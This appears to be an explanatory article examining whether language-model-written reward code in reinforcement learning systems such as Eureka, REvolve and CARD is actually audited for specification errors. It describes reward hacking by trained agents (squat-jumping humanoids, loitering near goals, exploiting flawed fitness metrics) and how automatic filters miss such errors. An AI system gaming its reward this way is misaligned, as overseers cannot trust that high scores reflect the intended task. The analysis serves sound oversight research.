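# Whether readable reward code written by language models gets audited for specification errors

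## What is model-written reward code, and why is it called interpretable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (such as a simulated robot or a game), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that calculates this number. For example, an engineer who wants a robotic hand to turn a cube writes a reward function that gives more reward for turning the cube than for dropping it, and the agent learns the finger movements through training. The result of training is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions.

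For most of the field's history, people wrote reward functions by hand. Since 2023, several research groups have had large language models write them instead, usually as a few dozen lines of Python. The groups often call this code interpretable because a person can read it and see what earns reward. The main alternative is a learned reward model, a neural network trained on human judgments or demonstrations, whose numerical weights mean little to a reader.

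An agent does not maximize the reward of a single step. In the standard definition, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, set out, it maximizes the return,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1},$$

where the $r$ are the rewards of successive steps and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Anyone who reads a reward function has to keep this sum in mind. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 0.1 at every step, continued indefinitely, adds up to 10, which is twice the value of a single immediate bonus of 5.

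The most obvious reward function is often useless for learning. A reward for opening a drawer could be 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise, but a robot arm that starts by moving at random will almost never open the drawer, so it has no rewards to learn from. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards, such as one for bringing the gripper close to the handle. Cao and colleagues warn that shaping can also bias the agent towards inferior policies. If the agent gets a small reward at every step for being close to the handle, it may collect the most reward by keeping its gripper there and leaving the drawer shut.

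A reward function contains a specification error when its highest-scoring behaviour is not the one its designers wanted. Reward hacking occurs when an agent gains high reward through such an error without doing the task. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) describes behaviours that exploit shortcuts in the reward function. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports a mild case, in which a language model wrote a reward function for a simulated humanoid that was supposed to run. The function rewarded forward speed and penalised energy use, strained joints and falling. Nothing in it distinguished running from jumping, and the humanoid learned something like a forward squat jump. The example does not show whether the squat jump was the highest-scoring behaviour or just the one that training happened to reach. After the reward function was revised, the humanoid learned a duck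 walk, with its torso close to the ground.

### A reward program, line by line

Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built, has GPT-4 write reward code for simulated robots. One of their illustrations is a program for a robotic hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. Simplified, and with shorter names, it looks like this:

```python
def reward(obj_angle, target_angle, fingertips, obj_place, spin):
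    misalignment = abs(dot(obj_angle, target_angle) - 1) / 2
    rotation = exp(-30 * misalignment)

    gap = smallest_distance(fingertips, obj_place)
    closeness = exp(-10 * gap)

    speed = length(spin)
    penalty = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5)) if speed > 0.5 else 0

    return 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * penalty
```

The first line lists the quantities that the program may use. They come directly from the simulator, so the code doesn't have to process images. The next two lines form the rotation term. When the object's orientation matches the target, misalignment is 0 and the exponential equals 1. At a misalignment of 0.1, the term falls to about 0.05. The multiplier 30 controls how steeply it falls; an earlier version used 20.

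The distance term works the same way. It equals 1 when a fingertip is at the object's position and shrinks as the nearest fingertip moves away. An earlier draft added the raw distance to the total, so the agent earned more the farther its fingertips stayed from the object. Ma and colleagues label the edit a change of "functional form", which is algebraically accurate but leaves out that the edit also reversed the incentive.

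The next term is the speed penalty, which looks intended to discourage spinning the object too fast. It is 0 up to a speed of 0.5, jumps to nearly 1 just above that, then shrinks to about 0.08 at a speed of 1 and below 0.001 at a speed of 2. An agent can therefore avoid the penalty by spinning the object slowly or very fast. Subtracting the exponential from 1 would have given a penalty that grows with speed. Ma and colleagues present the new term as one of their system's improvements and do not comment on its shape.

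The last line adds up the terms with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. Most model-written reward code computes a weighted sum like this one, and the weights matter as much as the terms.

### The Eureka loop

In Eureka, Ma and colleagues treat writing reward code as a search, rather than relying on the model to get a program right on the first attempt. Let $M$ be the simulated world, $R$ a candidate reward program, and $A_M(R)$ the policy produced by training on $R$. A separate fitness function $F$ measures how well a policy does the task. The goal is to find the $R$ that maximizes $F(A_M(R))$.

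A round begins with a prompt that contains a one-sentence description of the task, such as making the humanoid run as fast as possible, and general advice on format. It also includes the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent can observe, with any existing reward code left out. The program has to return the total reward and a list of its separate terms, and it may use only variables that exist in the simulator. GPT-4 then writes a batch of candidates independently, since some will not run.

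Eureka trains a separate policy with each candidate that runs, using a standard learning algorithm whose settings the benchmark's makers had tuned for the human-written reward function. It then ranks the policies by fitness. For the hand, fitness is the number of consecutive times the object comes within a small tolerance of its target orientation. For the humanoid, it is forward progress. Fitness functions like these are easy to state, but many are too sparse to learn from directly, so Eureka searches for a shaped reward function.

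Next, the system writes a plain-text summary, which Ma and colleagues call a reward reflection, of how the best candidate's fitness score and each of its reward terms changed during training. Three rules of thumb accompany the summary. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole program. If a term hardly changes during training, the agent cannot optimize it as written, and the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the others, the model should bring it into range. The next round's prompt includes the best program and its summary but no earlier history, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

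In one printed example, the best first-round program for the hand had only a rotation term. The summary listed that term's values, which rose from 0.03 and levelled off at around 0.3, and a success measure that rose to 9.29. GPT-4 replied that the rotation term seemed "mostly adequate" and proposed a penalty for large angular velocities, to encourage stable spinning. The penalty it wrote has the same odd shape as the one in the listing, with a higher threshold. The score in the next round was 10.43. Eureka trains each intermediate candidate only once, so a difference of this size could be chance, but the example shows that a malformed term can pass through the loop without lowering the score.

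Ma and colleagues report that the loop's reward code beat expert-written versions 83% of the time on 29 simulated tasks. When they removed the summaries of individual terms and left only the fitness score, the average normalized result on one of their two benchmarks fell by 28.6%. Because the loop selects for fitness, it can weed out specification errors that lower the fitness score but can't detect those that leave it unchanged. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness function "may not fully align with human intent". They offer a variant in which a person's comments replace the automatic summary, but the standard version has no step in which a person reads the reward code.

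An earlier system gave the language model much less freedom. In Language to Rewards, or L2R, which Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, introduced, people write the reward terms in advance. One language model fills in a template that describes the desired motion in ordinary English, and a second turns the description into calls to those ready-made terms. The reward always has the form

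$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Each $r_i$ is the difference between an actual value and its target, such as the robot's body height minus a desired height $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns this difference into a penalty that is smallest when the difference is zero, and $w_i$ is a weight. The language model sets the targets and the weights. L2R then uses a planner, rather than a trained policy, to recompute the best next movements at every control step. Yu and colleagues report that L2R reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a system that chained ready-made skills.

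Templates produce very short programs. When Ma and colleagues adapted L2R to their humanoid, one resulting reward function had only three calls, which set torso height to 1.1, torso speed to 3.6 and angle to target to 0. This function is very easy to read, but it scored zero, meaning it did no better than training on the fitness function directly. The newer systems perform better on hard tasks because the model can write any terms, but this also leaves more room for unusual mistakes.

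### What the authors claim, and on what evidence

In reinforcement learning, interpretability often refers to the agent. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, use the word for whether people can understand what an agent has learned, or how. Reward code does not make agents interpretable in this sense, because the policies trained on it are still neural networks, as opaque as any other. When reward code is called interpretable, the claim covers only the rule that the agent trained on.

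Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) make the claim of interpretability most directly in *TEXT2REWARD*, writing that their system produces "symbolic reward with high interpretability", whereas reward models based on neural networks "are not interpretable". Their experiments measure how well agents perform. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated code did about as well as or better than expert-written code, and six new movements succeeded in at least 94% of test runs. The experiments did not test whether readers could explain a program or predict what an agent would do with it.

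The nearest thing to evidence is a passage in which Xie and colleagues use the generated code to explain their results. On a door-opening task, one version learned poorly, and they traced this to a missing term for the change in the door's position. So experts can at least sometimes find a gap in a reward program by reading it. But Xie and colleagues had seen the learning curves and already knew which program had done badly. Finding a fault beforehand, with no hint that there is one, is harder.

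Ma and colleagues contrast their "free-form, white-box reward code" with earlier methods that output only reward values. They also say that reward design methods should be compatible with human oversight, to assure safety and alignment. To show that the generated code is readable, they print two reward functions side by side in their appendix, for a task in which two hands push two blocks to separate goals. The human-written function is long and cluttered with disabled lines left over from earlier attempts. The generated one, which they call "clean and interpretable", has descriptive names and a comment for each part.

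The generated version is certainly easier to read, but it appears to describe a different task. The human version compares a left block with a left target and a right block with a right target. The generated version takes the position of one object and rewards its closeness to both goals. If the variable names mean what they seem to mean, the goal terms peak when one object sits at either goal, and a second block plays no part. The appendix does not discuss this and gives no score for that program. Even without this problem, one pair of programs that the authors chose would be weak support for a general claim about readability.

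Hazra and colleagues make the strongest claim about safety. Their system, REvolve, evolves a population of reward programs using human preferences between videos. They compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a neural network learns to predict people's preferences and its predictions serve as the reward. They argue that REvolve is "more suitable for safety-critical applications, such as autonomous driving" because its reward functions are executable Python. For this they cite a news article about a jailbreak, a prompt that got ChatGPT past its restrictions. The article may bear on the weaknesses of models trained with RLHF, but it doesn't compare them with reward code that someone has read. In simulated driving, running and door-opening, REvolve did better than Eureka and expert-designed rewards, both on hand-written fitness measures and in people's preferences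 between videos, but Hazra and colleagues did not measure readability.

In their blog post on L2R, *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, Yu and Xia (2023) are more guarded. They list interpretability among the reasons for using reward functions as the link between language and robot, but they call the plain-English motion description "a more interpretable interface" for users than the reward function itself. They kept to ready-made reward terms because models still struggled to write a correct reward function from scratch, and users would have to understand the code to correct the errors.

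Readable reward code can still help a reader check what behavior it rewards. For the drawer task, Eureka wrote a program with three terms. Two reward closeness to the handle and can never exceed 1 each. The third is the exponential of 20 times the drawer's opening, which equals 1 when the drawer is shut and about 2,440 at the opening that counts as success. A reader can calculate from the code, but not from the weights of a learned reward model, that an agent receives at most 3 per step for staying at the handle with the drawer shut, and hundreds of times more for opening the drawer far enough to succeed.

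The calculation protects nobody, however, unless someone does it. Reward code works as a safeguard only if it is readable, somebody reads it (preferably auditing it, that is, examining it to find specification errors), the reader notices any error, and somebody corrects the error before training starts. The published claims concern the first condition. The other three depend on what people do, and later sections cover the evidence on each. Readable code can easily go uncorrected until after training. The early distance term in Eureka's program for the hand, which rewarded keeping the fingertips away from the object, was perfectly legible. A later round of the loop replaced it, but only after an agent had trained on it, and Ma and colleagues do not record whether anyone had read it by then.

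## How many reward candidates are generated, and how many does anyone read?

Ma and colleagues print only a small share of the reward programs that their system, Eureka, generates. For each task they run five independent searches of five rounds each, and GPT-4 writes 16 candidates per round. That makes 400 programs per task and 11,600 over the 29 tasks. They found that 16 candidates were enough to include at least one working program in the first round of every task. REvolve generates as many candidates per generation as Eureka, according to Hazra and colleagues.

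Two later systems work on a similar scale. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write rewards for a robotic hand that turns objects by touch. It tested five models with four ways of writing the prompt and ran five searches for each pairing. Each search produced 20 candidates, for a total of 100 per pairing and 2,000 overall, all for a single task. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which writes eight candidates in each of five rounds. Cardenoso and Caarls ran it ten times on each of five tasks, producing 400 candidates per task, or 480 if the initial batch is additional to the five rounds.

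Other systems generate far fewer candidates. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, a system designed to make the search more efficient. CARD prompts the model for one program and revises it twice, so a run yields three candidates, plus replacements for any that crash. It used about 14,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per task, compared with about 663,000 for one Eureka search.

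*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the agent learns from a fixed set of past runs and never acts in the simulator while it learns. The reward code assigns a number to each recorded step. The system writes five programs per round, for a total of 10 on simpler tasks and 15 on harder ones. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with ten candidates. It gives the model a different "persona" for each one, such as a preference for cautious or exploratory rewards, and rewrites some of the programs as training proceeds.

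| System | Candidates per task | Automatic filter | Selection rule | Reading of code that the authors describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, Ma and colleagues | 400 | Program must run | Highest fitness | Comments on selected programs |
| Text2Touch, Field and colleagues | 100 per model and prompt, 2,000 in all | Program must run | Most rotation targets reached | Comparison of how five models build their rewards |
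| LEARN-Opt, Cardenoso and Caarls | 400 | Program must run and return the right shape and type | Majority vote of three model-written scoring programs | Analysis of the inputs after one task failed |
| CARD, Sun and colleagues | 3 per run | Program must run, then rank successful runs above failed ones | Second revision is final | Analysis of crashing code and one case study |
| PROF, Sun and colleagues | 10 or 15 | Program must run | Highest score in a comparison with an expert's run | Case study and analysis of changes between rounds |
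| WATERFALL, Triantafyllidis and colleagues | 10, plus rewrites | Format check, then a model's review of the code | Model's comparisons of images from rollouts | A model reads the code at each checkpoint |

### What the automatic filters can catch

The simplest filter runs the program and discards it if it crashes. Across their 12 tasks, Sun and colleagues measured crash rates of 48% for Text2Reward, 17% for Eureka, 12% for CARD and 6% for L2R, in which the model only sets the parameters of ready-made terms. When they examined the faulty code, they often found undefined variables or departures from the required template. In Text2Touch, the share of programs that ran ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 to 93% for DeepSeek-R1.

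In a large batch, it is very unlikely that every program crashes. If a share $e$ of programs crash, independently of one another, the chance that all 16 in a batch crash is $e^{16}$. Even at a 48% crash rate, that is about 1 in 125,000. A large batch may well also contain a program without specification errors, but this helps only if the selection rule prefers it to the flawed ones.

LEARN-Opt also checks the shape and type of the output. It trains in 4,096 copies of the simulation at once, so the reward program has to return a separate number for each copy. When a program fails, the system sends the error back to the model for repair. Neither check examines which behavior the program rewards. Eureka's early distance term, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingertips away from the object, would have passed both because it returned a valid number at every step.

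WATERFALL has a language model read the code before training. A fixed check first confirms that the batch contains the required candidates and that each has the basic structure of a program. The model then reviews each program for viability and for compliance with a code contract, the rules for how a program must fit into the simulation. Programs that fail go back for repair. A reward function can follow all these rules and still reward the wrong behaviour.

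A later step in WATERFALL comes closer to an audit. At each checkpoint during training, a model receives a candidate's code, its history, the latest rankings and the first and last images of a run. The model can let the candidate continue, drop it, declare the task complete or rewrite the program. One of the two kinds of rewrite is meant for suspected errors in the reward. By then, an agent has trained on the program for at least half a million steps.

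Triantafyllidis and colleagues also withhold the task description from the model, to test whether a system can discover useful goals by exploring. But a model that does not know what the designers wanted can only compare the code with its own guess. The researchers acknowledge that the same behaviour can fit several objectives. In one control experiment, they had a model assess each program separately instead of comparing candidates. The model declared the task complete after a million steps, although the agents had not solved it.

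CARD's second filter tests the reward function on previously recorded runs. Sun and colleagues call a reward function order-preserving if successful runs earn more reward per step than failed ones. In practice, they accept a function that gets this order right more than 80% of the time. If a revised function falls short, CARD skips training and tells the model that the change may have been a mistake. Because this test examines what the function rewards, it could catch some specification errors that a crash test would miss.

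However, a faulty reward program can pass CARD's check because the check compares returns per step. Suppose a successful run takes 20 steps at a reward of 0.5 each, while a failed run loiters near the goal for 200 steps at 0.3 each. With a discount factor of 0.99, the successful run has a return of about 9.1 and the failed run about 26.0, so an agent that maximizes return would loiter. But when CARD divides each return by the number of steps, the successful run gets 0.46 and the failed run 0.13, so the program passes.

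Sun and colleagues chose the average because successful runs end early, so longer failed runs can collect more reward. The average is sensible for comparing runs of different lengths, but the agent still trains on the total. CARD trains an agent on each program that passes and reports the success rate to the model, so an agent that loiters instead of finishing would probably show up after training.

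PROF compares programs without training any agents. Its central assumption is that a good reward function should give an expert's run a higher return than other runs. The score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{data}} + p_{\text{noise}}),$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the share of recorded runs whose return does not exceed the expert's, with a tolerance of 1%, and $p_{\text{noise}}$ is the share of 10,000 noisy copies of the expert's run that score lower. Such a test could expose a reversed distance term if the dataset included runs in which the hand stayed away from the object. It could not expose an exploit that appears in none of the recorded runs. The danger is smaller in PROF's own setting than in Eureka's, because algorithms that learn from fixed data usually stay close to the recorded actions.

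### What selection by fitness passes on

After the filters, most of these systems choose among candidates by how well the trained agents score on a fitness function. As in Eureka, this removes only the specification errors that lower the score. If the fitness function itself has an error, the search will favour any candidate whose agent benefits from it, and a larger search is more likely to produce such a candidate.

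For example, Cardenoso and Caarls wrote a metric for the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. It is the average squared angle of the pole, so lower is better. The formula omits the cart's position and the length of the episode, although the episode ends if the cart leaves the track. A policy that let the cart drift off the end with the pole upright could therefore score as well as one that balanced the pole in place. Cardenoso and Caarls used this metric to rank Eureka's candidates in their comparison. They do not report that any agent behaved this way, but doing so would not have lowered a candidate's rank.

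Sun and colleagues' results with PROF suggest that the reward program with the highest ranking score does not always train the best agent. PROF keeps every program it writes and selects the one with the highest score, so the winning score cannot fall as rounds are added. The trained agents' performance rose at first and then fell, peaking after one round of revision on locomotion tasks and two on mazes. Sun and colleagues warn that further rounds risk instability through reward hacking. They ran each search only once, so chance may account for part of the decline.

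In Text2Touch, fitness is the number of successive rotation targets the hand reaches. In simulation, the winning reward programs produced 5.3 to 5.5 full rotations per episode, compared with 4.9 for a human-written reward. But their episodes lasted only 23 to 24 seconds, compared with 27 for the human-written reward and a maximum of 30, because the hand strayed too far from the task sooner. The selection rule favoured speed and gave no separate credit for stability. On the real hand, the three policies that Field and colleagues tested were faster on average than the human-designed one and at least as stable. They attribute this to the richer signals from physical touch sensors. The trade-off therefore did no visible harm, but the fitness score could not have predicted this.

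Hazra and colleagues object to fitness functions more generally. If people could design a good fitness measure, they write, "one could arguably design an effective reward function just as easily". This seems too strong for tasks with a clear end state. Twenty of Eureka's 29 tasks have a yes-or-no test of success, which is much easier to write than a shaped reward function. The objection is more convincing for driving, where no single test captures what people want, and REvolve relies on human evaluators instead. Running falls in between, because forward progress is easy to measure but leaves out how the robot moves, as Eureka's squat-jumping humanoid showed.

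LEARN-Opt is designed to work without a human-written fitness function. A language model writes three scoring programs from a description of the system and the task, and a majority vote among them selects the winning candidate. The vote can protect against a mistake in one program, but it offers less protection against a misunderstanding common to all three, which is possible because the same model writes them from the same description. Cardenoso and Caarls checked the votes against their own metrics on 150 sets of results. Agreement improved as they increased the number of programs to three and got worse when each program used more metrics. This check measures only agreement with the human metrics, so it would not reveal an error in them.

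### How long would it take to read them?

If a reader takes five minutes per program, reading all 400 candidates for one Eureka task would take about 33 hours. Reading only the 25 programs that win a round would take about 2 hours, and reading only the five that win a search would take 25 minutes. For all 29 tasks, reading every candidate would take about 970 hours, or 24 working weeks, and reading the 145 search winners would take about 12 hours.

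Five minutes per program is an assumption, and probably too short for an audit that includes calculations. At half an hour per program, the figures for one task become 200 hours, 12.5 hours and 2.5 hours. Even then, the number of candidates explains only why people would leave most of them unread, not why they would leave the selected one unread. In the smaller systems, it hardly explains why the rejected candidates would go unread either. At five minutes each, a person could read CARD's three programs in 15 minutes, WATERFALL's first ten in 50 minutes and PROF's entire output for a task in at most 75 minutes.

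Correcting errors before training would be harder. Eureka selects the best programs only after training, so a reviewer would have to read every program that doesn't crash. At the 17% crash rate that Sun and colleagues measured, that would be about 330 programs per task, or nearly 28 hours of reading.

Some of these projects train in two stages, though, which leaves a convenient point for an audit between them. Field and colleagues gave each Text2Touch candidate a short run of 150 million simulation steps. They then trained the best program from each of the 20 pairings of model and prompt from scratch five times, for 8 billion steps each. The short runs add up to at most 300 billion steps and the long ones to 800 billion. Most of the training therefore came after only 20 programs were left, which a person could have read in 1 hour and 40 minutes. Ma and colleagues likewise trained five new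 agents on each final reward function.

The fitness functions would be the quickest code to audit. There is only one per task, so auditing the 29 in Eureka would take less than two and a half hours at the same speed. An error in one of them can also affect the choice among all 400 candidates.

### How readable are the winners?

These estimates depend on how difficult the programs are to read. Field and colleagues offer some measurements, which they present as evidence of better interpretability. They counted the variables that each reward function takes from the simulator and the lines of code in its body, and calculated its Halstead volume. This last measure comes from software engineering and is defined as

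$$V = N \log_2 n,$$

where $N$ is the total number of operators and operands (such as plus signs, variables and constants) and $n$ is the number of distinct ones. A longer program with a larger vocabulary has a higher volume.

| Reward function | Variables | Lines | Halstead volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 66 | 111 | 2,576 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 | 24 | 370 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 31 | 211 |
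| GPT-4o | 8 | 35 | 317 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 27 | 281 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 43 | 994 |

The model-written winners have roughly a tenth as many variables as the human-written version and between a fifth and two fifths as many lines. Field and colleagues call them "an order of magnitude shorter and simpler", which overstates the difference in length. The winners are 24 to 43 lines long, so a first reading in five minutes seems realistic.

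Size is only a rough guide to whether a reader will find an error. The early version of Eureka's distance term, which reversed the incentive, has a lower Halstead volume than the corrected version because it uses fewer operators and constants. A short program can also be wrong because it omits something. The simulator in Text2Touch offers more than 70 variables, and a reward function that uses seven of them places no direct constraint on the rest. To notice that a variable is missing, a reader has to know which ones were available, and the reward code doesn't list them.

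Field and colleagues found that o3-mini wrote extensive comments in its programs linking its choice of weights to the results of earlier rounds. Such comments may help a reader follow the model's reasoning, but they describe what a term is meant to do, and the agent trains only on what the term computes. Field and colleagues did not test whether people understood the shorter programs better or found more errors in them.

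### What reading do the papers record?

Several of these research groups clearly read some of the reward code. Field and colleagues compare their five models' programs in detail, noting that most models combine a few separate terms for contact, position and success, and that only DeepSeek-R1 uses a set of points on the object to track position and orientation together. In the CARD paper, Sun and colleagues follow one program for unlocking a door through its two revisions. They observe that the first draft had an orientation term that the model had never implemented, and that the first revision, which removed it, did not improve performance. The PROF paper includes a case study of why some generated reward functions beat the originals, and analyzes how the code changed between rounds.

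Like Xie and colleagues with their door-opening task, these authors were mostly trying to explain results they already had, rather than asking before training what behaviour would score highest. Triantafyllidis and colleagues do carry out what they call an audit. They rechecked all 11 cases in which WATERFALL had marked a task complete, to see whether enough of the agents had really completed it, and ten passed. This is useful evidence about how well the system assesses behaviour, but it does not involve reading the reward code.

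When Eureka did badly at opening a cabinet in their tests, Cardenoso and Caarls examined its inputs and traced the failure to a gap between the stated objective and the source code the model had received. They also found that the fitness function in a released version of Eureka used, for two walking robots, an internal variable that was not directly among the observations given to the model. They rewrote the function to use forward speed. So researchers sometimes read scoring code carefully, at least when they have to adapt it or work out why something failed.

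None of this establishes how often people read reward code in practice. Researchers who look at a few programs while debugging a search have little reason to mention it in a paper, where space for routine work is limited. Surveys or laboratory notes would be better evidence of what people do.

Released files can help show how many errors an audit would have found. Ma and colleagues promised to publish all of Eureka's generated reward functions, and Cardenoso and Caarls have published their raw results. WATERFALL saves a copy of the code at every checkpoint, partly so that people can audit it afterwards. With complete records, an outside reader could examine both the losing and winning candidates and see whether selection had removed the flawed programs or promoted them.

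## When people give feedback, do they see the code?

Several research groups have built versions of these systems in which people give feedback between rounds. In nearly every case, people watch videos of trained agents and a language model edits the reward code in response to their feedback, although this would be a natural point for someone to read the code.

### Comments on a video

Text2Reward shows its user a video of the agent after each round of training. The user comments in ordinary language, and GPT-4 rewrites the reward program with the comment in its prompt. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open a cabinet by pulling either the handle or the edge of the door. A user who sees the robot pull the edge, which might damage the furniture and the robot, can comment that it should use the handle.

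In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the person giving feedback saw the video and the learning curve (a plot of performance during training) "without any code". The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so the results show that GPT-4 can act on comments from people who understand the system well, but not whether other users would write equally useful comments.

The main test of feedback was a task in which a robot arm picks up a cube, places it on another cube and lets go without disturbing it. GPT-4's first reward programs did not solve the task reliably. When the prompt had included an expert-written reward function for a different task, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. The gain was smaller when the prompt had no example. A viewer can report that the arm never releases the cube, but the model still has to identify which term of the reward to change, and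 that is probably harder in a poor program.

A second test used a simulated four-legged robot and the instruction to lie down, which doesn't specify which way up the robot should be. After watching the result, the user asked for the torso to be "top down, not bottom up", and an agent trained on the revised program did this. The video made the question of orientation obvious, while reading the first program would have helped only someone who had already thought about it.

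### Four comments on a humanoid

Ma and colleagues tested the variant of Eureka that takes a person's comments on the running humanoid and generates one program per round instead of 16. They kept the comments as colloquial as possible so that writing them would not require expertise, and seem to have written the comments themselves.

The printed exchange contains four comments. The first two describe the squat jump and the duck walk, and the third reports that the robot is hopping on one foot. In the fourth, which is about the program, the commenter points out that GPT-4's latest revision had removed a penalty for a low torso and asks for it back. GPT-4 apologized for the oversight and restored the penalty.

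Whoever wrote the fourth comment must have compared the two versions of the program, or at least the short descriptions that GPT-4 added to them. The comment does not mention how the robot moved, so the correction may have come before an agent trained on the faulty version. If so, this would be a rare case of someone reading reward code, noticing an error and having it corrected before training.

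But the check was not thorough. The same revision had also dropped a reward for torso height, which the comment does not mention and GPT-4 did not restore. Two other faulty terms stayed in the program from the second version to the fifth. One is supposed to penalize jumping, but it adds up a count over all the copies of the robot that train in parallel and subtracts the total from every copy's reward, so a robot that jumps loses exactly as much as one that doesn't. The other has the code comment "Reward for alternating leg movements", but it measures the gap between two joint positions at a single moment, so a robot can collect it by holding the joints apart without alternating them.

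Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos. One showed the agent trained with these comments, and the other showed the best agent from the standard loop. The students had varying knowledge of reinforcement learning and had not worked on the project. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. The vote is good evidence that the comments improved this agent's running style, but it covers only one pair of agents, and the students were not judging the code.

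### Ratings and tick boxes

REvolve collects feedback on a larger scale. In each generation, Hazra and colleagues had ten evaluators judge 20 pairs of videos each, for a total of 1,400 comparisons over seven generations. The videos lasted 30 to 40 seconds. For each pair, the evaluator chose the better video or declared a tie, then ticked boxes for aspects of the behaviour that were satisfactory or needed work.

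The choices determine each program's fitness through Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Every program starts at 1,500. If programs $A$ and $B$ have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected score of $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}},$$

and after the comparison its rating changes by $32\,(f - E_A)$, where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A win between equals is worth 16 points. A program rated 1,400 that beats one rated 1,600 gains about 24.

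A template turns the ticked boxes into a sentence for GPT-4, which changes one term of a program or combines terms from two programs. In one printed example, evaluators were satisfied with a car's lane keeping but not with its steering. The program gave a bonus that shrank as steering became more variable, and GPT-4 squared the measure of variability. If the multiplier in the formula is 1, this raises the bonus from 0.61 to 0.78 at half the reference level of variability and lowers it from 0.14 to 0.02 at twice the reference level. This sensible edit reduced the bonus less for small corrections and more for large swerves, and the evaluators got it without knowing that the formula existed.

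To find out how much the human feedback added, Hazra and colleagues also ran REvolve with a hand-written fitness function and automatic summaries of the reward terms. A new group of evaluators compared the resulting agents.

| Task | Fitness, automatic feedback | Fitness, human feedback | Elo rating, automatic feedback | Elo rating, human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1,529 | 1,575 |
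| Humanoid running (average speed) | 4.71 | 5.67 | 1,514 | 1,586 |
| Door opening | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1,524 | 1,594 |

By the Elo formula, these gaps correspond to an expected score of 57% to 60% for the agents trained with human feedback. When Hazra and colleagues gave Eureka the same kind of feedback, the expected scores were 61% to 67%. The human-guided searches also beat the automatic searches on the hand-written fitness measures, even though the automatic searches optimized those measures directly. Each result comes from only two random seeds, so the size of the gains is uncertain, but their direction is the same on all three tasks.

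### The best and worst of six videos

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that built L2R, ask even less of the viewer in *ICPL*. Their system, In-Context Preference Learning, has a language model write six working reward programs per round and trains an agent on each. A person watches six videos and enters the numbers of the best and the worst. The model then receives the code of both programs, the values their reward terms took during training and a description of how the preferred programs have changed. After five rounds, the person picks an overall winner.

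Choosing the best of six takes five pairwise comparisons, and choosing the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds of this, plus a final choice among the five winners, take $5 \times 9 + 4 = 49$ comparisons. When simulated viewers made the choices, ICPL needed at least 30 times fewer comparisons than older methods, which train a neural network on people's preferences.

Yu and colleagues also recruited seven student volunteers with no experience of the tasks. Five of them worked on standard benchmark tasks. On a four-legged running task, their choices led to a score of 11.1, compared with 9.4 when the model wrote the same number of programs without feedback and 12.0 with a simulated viewer who always knew the true scores. Yu and colleagues count the volunteers' feedback as an improvement on three of the five tasks.

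The other two volunteers worked on making a humanoid jump like a person, a task that had no fitness function. Most often, the robot lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. This looked odd, but the robot left the ground, so it would have counted as a jump under a simple measure. In the first round, one volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs and failed to take off. Later versions bent both legs, lowered the upper body and jumped. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the final jump to the best result obtained without feedback.

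Yu and colleagues describe concurrent work by Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) in which people also rank the movements of a four-legged robot. In *Video2Reward*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) automate the viewing as well. A person supplies a video of an animal or human moving in the desired way, software compares the animal's or human's joint positions with the robot's, and a language model receives the result as text. They report a score more than 37.6% higher than earlier systems that use language models to write rewards.

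| System | Who gives feedback | What they see | What they return | Who edits the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward, Xie and colleagues | The authors, acting as users | Video and learning curve | Comments | GPT-4 |
| Eureka with human feedback, Ma and colleagues | Apparently the authors | The robot's motion and, at least once, the code or a description of it | Comments | GPT-4 |
| REvolve, Hazra and colleagues | Ten evaluators per generation | Pairs of videos | Preferences and ticked boxes | GPT-4 |
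| ICPL, Yu and colleagues | Seven volunteers | Six videos per round | The best and the worst | GPT-4o |
| Video2Reward, Zeng and colleagues | Software | Joint positions in two videos | Text | A language model |

### What watching catches

A reward function usually permits many behaviours, and reading it does not reveal which one training will produce. Ma and colleagues note that how well a reward function works depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. A careful reader of their first humanoid program might have listed jumping as a possibility, but anyone could see the squat jump in a few seconds of video.

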